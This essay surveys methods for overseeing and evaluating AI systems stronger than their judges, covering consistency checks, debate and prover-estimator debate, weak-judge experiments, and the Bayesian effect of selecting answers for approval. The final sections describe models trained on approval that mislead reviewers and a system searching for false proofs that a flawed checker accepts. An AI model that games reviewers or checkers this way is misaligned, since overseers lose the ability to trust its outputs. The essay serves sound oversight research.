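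Nobody had to rely on such grades, because the engines could play each other. The rules determine who wins, so the results can rank the engines even if no human spectator understands the play. For many other tasks, researchers score a system against answers from human experts, which hides any ability beyond the experts'. Manheim gives the example of a system that detects a cancer no radiologist can see. The system's score goes down because the experts' answer is "no cancer". It may take a year for the patient's illness to prove the system right, and somebody would then have to go back and check the system's answer.

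The problem is worse with treatment. If a system recommends a drug that doctors consider unsuitable, they will refuse to prescribe it, so nobody will see what would have happened. But a hospital could run a trial, giving some volunteers the system's choice of treatment and others the doctors' choice, and count how many in each group recover. Manheim therefore goes too far in concluding that people would be unable to tell that the system was better. Still, an ethics committee would have to approve treatments that doctors think harmful, and the trial might take years.

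People can rank systems without having them compete, just as they can rank weather forecasters by comparing each forecast with the weather that followed. With or without a contest, something other than human opinion has to determine which system did better. Some websites rank chatbots through contests in which visitors pick the answer they prefer from two, but these contests measure how well the chatbots please visitors.

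### Judging research without knowing the answer

Research offers a good comparison because researchers can measure only some parts of it. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments. In each of eight tasks, the model designed experiments for a separate coding program to run on a fixed problem with a measurable score. The best model, Opus 5.5, matched the best human expert with less than half the computing, a 2.3-fold advantage (margin of error 1.15 to 4.37). People could use the scores to tell whether its experiments had worked, without relying on their own opinion of them.

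No such score exists for deciding which projects are worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to rate proposals from 1 to 5, discuss their disagreements in pairs, and revise their ratings. They kept the 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers were confident and the ratings differed by at least two points, then asked models to choose the proposal the researchers preferred in each pair. The best model, Fable 5, chose it 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers.

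With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points, so even 60% is hard to distinguish from guessing. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored close to 50%, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

The human agreement figure is also less reliable than it looks. To calculate it, Baig and colleagues took a rating for each proposal from a researcher in a different discussion pair. Agreement rose to 83% when they included only the pairs where one other researcher had rated both proposals, but that left just 50 of the 92 pairs. A commenter on the *TASTE* announcement estimated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, which is little time to form a considered opinion.

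A bigger problem is that nobody carried out the projects to see which succeeded, so TASTE measures only agreement with experienced researchers. While models are worse than researchers at judging projects, more agreement probably means better judgement. But a model with far better judgement than the researchers would disagree with them whenever they were wrong, and it would lose points each time, like Manheim's cancer detector.

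### Catching a system in a contradiction

People can sometimes show that a superhuman system has made a mistake without knowing the right answer. If a forecaster gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup and a 40% chance of getting through the group stage, at least one figure is wrong, because a team can't win without getting through. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* turns this into a general method. The tester asks the system questions whose true answers must be related in a particular way, then checks whether the system's answers are related in that way.

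Chess provides many such relations. In a position without pawns or castling, rotating the board can't change who is winning. If a player has only one legal move, making it can't change the game value. Which side is called White doesn't matter either, if the pieces and the turn to move are swapped as well. Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr tested Leela on hundreds of thousands of positions. Leela gives each position a value between −1 for a loss and 1 for a win. The researchers counted how often two values that should have matched were more than 0.5 apart.

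The chess program Leela's estimate of the chance of winning changed by a large amount in 0.09% of 200,000 positions when researchers rotated or reflected the board, and in 0.01% of 400,000 positions after a forced move. In 0.03% of positions, it changed that much after Leela's own recommended move. In one of these, from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning before Black made the recommended move and 0% afterward. Letting Leela search eight times as many positions made failures only three to seven times rarer. A program designed to find contradictions found up to nine times as many large ones as random testing did.

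The researchers also asked two language models of the time about future events. They counted a violation as strong if it exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rule | Strong violations, GPT-3.5 | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances that an event will and won't happen add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Some quantities can only go one way, such as the 100 m world record | 42.0% | 16.0% |
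| P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

These models date from 2023, so the rates can't be used to judge current models. The rows are also not quite comparable, because the last rule had a stricter threshold. For that rule, the researchers took the square root of the difference between the two sides, so a gap of just 0.04 counted as strong. This explains part of GPT-4's poor result on that rule.

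Failing a check proves that something is wrong, but a system can pass without its answers being right. An engine that called every position a draw would pass all the chess tests. A forecaster that answered "50%" to every yes-or-no question would satisfy the first, second and fourth rules in the table. A more sophisticated system could also give answers that are consistent with each other but false.

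Training a system to pass these checks may not help much, because fixing the contradictions that people look for doesn't necessarily fix the others. When the researchers instructed GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, strong violations of the first rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. But violations of the rewording rule rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and GPT-4 did not clearly improve on the fourth rule.

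### Two systems arguing in front of a judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge, who decides which one wins. The idea is that a judge who could never work out the answer may still be able to settle one small disagreement between the systems.

Suppose Alice claims to know the total of a ledger with about a million entries, and Bob says her total is wrong. The judge can only add two numbers at a time.

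1. Alice gives separate totals for the two halves of the ledger, and the judge confirms that they add up to the total Alice claimed.
2. Bob says which half has the wrong total.
3. Alice splits that half in two and gives a total for each part, and so on.
4. After twenty rounds, a single entry is left, and the judge looks it up.

If Alice's original total is wrong, at least one of her totals for the two halves must also be wrong. Bob can therefore always point to a false claim, and Alice eventually has to misreport an entry that the judge can see. If Alice is right, every part that Bob challenges is right, and Bob loses. The judge does twenty additions and reads one line. A debate relies on a well-informed opponent to choose what to check, whereas in sum-check the verifier asks the prover random questions.

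Arguments about other subjects can narrow in the same way. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of two systems arguing about a large piece of software. One claims that a function gives a wrong result, the other defends the function step by step, and they end up disagreeing about which version of a library the software uses. A person can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

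### An argument with a flaw that nobody can find

Bob could expose Alice because he had added up the ledger himself and knew which half was wrong. He can't always find the wrong part. Suppose Alice claims that a number is prime when it is really the product of two enormous random primes. She divides all the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob can run the Miller–Rabin test and be practically certain that at least one of these claims is false. To say which, he would have to find a factor, and much of the world's encryption depends on nobody being able to do that.

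So Bob picks a range, Alice divides it into smaller ranges, and Bob almost certainly challenges a true claim. In this example the judge could run the Miller–Rabin test too, but most subjects have no comparable test. Bob could tell the judge only that he is sure there is a mistake but can't find it, and a dishonest Bob would say the same about a good argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and note that Beth Barnes had reported it in earlier debate experiments in 2020.

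Their solution is a prover-estimator debate. Alice still breaks her claim into subclaims, but Bob no longer has to find the flaw and only estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. She gains points if she is right and loses points if she is wrong.

Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob says that the main claim is false and that each subclaim has a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks a subclaim and says Bob's probability is too low, she gains 0.1 if the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. Because she can't identify the false subclaim either, she gains nothing on average: 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

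This creates a difficulty for an honest Alice. If all ten subclaims are true and Bob gives the same estimates, Alice can pick any of them, say "too low", and be sure of gaining 0.1. But Bob has denied a true conclusion at a cost of only 0.1, and with more subclaims it would cost him even less. The full protocol therefore raises the stakes in later rounds, and its guarantee for honest provers needs several assumptions:

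- Alice can break the claim down in a way that lets her answer every subclaim herself.
- The argument is stable, so that small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion.
- The human judge is right about the small question at the end.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure stability with a number ρ. If each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing. When 400 out of 600 studies find that a drug works, a critic would have to throw out a quarter of the favourable ones to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. A conclusion that needs all 600 steps to be right has a ρ of 600. Long mathematical proofs are usually like this, so the debate protocol may reject them even if they are correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply Lean proofs for the mathematical parts and argue only about the rest.

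The guarantee against a dishonest Alice doesn't require stability. It states that Bob can hold down her average reward with an effort comparable to hers, but "comparable" depends on the number of subclaims. The bound on Bob's effort includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims at each step, and for ten subclaims that is already about a billion. The guarantees are also about averages over many questions and about debaters whose training has succeeded, so they don't show that the right side wins any particular debate. (The first version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which the current version corrects.)

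### Experiments with weaker judges

Early experiments with debate gave mixed results. Debate helped judges in 2023 and 2024 when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. When Zachary Kenton and colleagues let judges see all the material in 2024, the benefit was smaller and less consistent. Much of the early success may therefore have come from debaters passing on evidence, which doesn't help a judge who has all the evidence but can't work out what follows from it.

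In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a weaker AI model judge a stronger model's answers to programming problems and logic puzzles. The stronger model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed, and the weaker model decided whether the answer was correct. The researchers compared this with consultancy, in which the proposer argues for its answer without a critic.

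Debate improved the judges' verdicts in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. In the three where it helped, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and removing the later exchanges had no measurable effect. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two pairings where it didn't help, the judges checked much less once a critic had spoken. They took the critic's word, although the criticism was useful as a guide to what to check.

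*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments in which 507 people judged claims about unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects, such as mirror life. The researchers arranged for about half to start with a false belief about the subject. After reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, people chose the true statement 57.6% of the time, up from 41.3%. In the consultancy version, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

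This is an improvement, but the judges were still wrong more than 40% of the time on questions with only two possible answers. The debate group also started lower, so it had more room to improve. Carro and colleagues write that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but their statistical test does not support this (p = 1.0). Groups that combined their votes using weights did best, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

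AI judges had less consistent results. In one comparison, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0% with debate, though the drop could be due to chance. In panels of similar AI judges, those in the minority gave in to the majority more often when they were right than when they were wrong.

The weakest judges may do better when models collaborate than when they debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step and presented what they agreed on. Compared with debate, this helped the weakest judge by 6.3% on average but made the two stronger ones slightly worse. The danger is that two models that share a mistake will agree about it.

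All these experiments used questions with known answers, because the researchers needed to score the results. The judges knew less than the debaters, but none of the questions were beyond all human knowledge. A 2025 study by Joshua Engels and colleagues, cited by Elasky and colleagues, found that debate did better than three other kinds of oversight, but that all four worked less well as the system under oversight became stronger.

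### When answers are selected for approval

The debaters in Carro and colleagues' experiment had not trained against the people who judged them, but developers train many AI systems to produce answers that people rate highly. This training makes the answers better on the whole, but it also makes people's approval weaker evidence that any one answer is right.

Suppose a reviewer approves 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. On a hard question, a system is equally likely to be right or wrong, and if it is wrong then all its drafts are wrong. If it submits one draft at random and the reviewer approves, Bayes' rule gives

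P(right) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

Now suppose the system writes 20 drafts, can predict what the reviewer will think of each, and submits one that the reviewer will approve if there is one. If the system is right, it will almost certainly have such a draft. If it is wrong, each draft has a 10% chance of fooling the reviewer, so the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. (This assumes that the drafts succeed or fail independently.)

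| Drafts to choose from | Chance of approval if right | Chance of approval if wrong | Chance of being right, given approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 41% | 71% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 88% | 53% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 50% |

The reviewer is equally careful in every row, and would approve 90% of correct drafts and 10% of wrong drafts if they were picked at random. But with 20 drafts, approval raises the chance that the answer is right from 50% to only 53%. Training can unintentionally have the same effect if the system gets better at persuading reviewers than at doing the task.

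In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes to judge a language model's answers before and after it was trained on human approval. The training made the model more convincing but no better at the tasks. After it, people accepted wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and 18 on programming problems. A one-sided argument can have a similar effect even without special training. Elasky and colleagues found that when the proposer of an answer argued for it without a critic, judges became more willing to accept the answer whether it was right or wrong.

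A second reviewer can restore much of the lost evidence. If they have the same error rates as the first but make different mistakes, and the system didn't choose the draft with them in mind, their approval raises the chance that the draft is correct from 53% to 91%. Their approval may add almost nothing if they share the first reviewer's training and blind spots. It also stops being independent evidence once developers use it to train the next version of the system.

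Selecting for answers that get approved does no harm when wrong answers have no chance of approval. A system can submit a billion faulty proofs to a sound proof checker, and the checker will reject them all. An interactive proof with an error probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ gives a cheating prover almost no chance of success even after a billion attempts, as long as the questions are random each time. But Lean's kernel accepted some false proofs before it was repaired in July 2026. Mathematicians were extremely unlikely to write one by accident, but a system that kept trying until the kernel accepted something might have found one.
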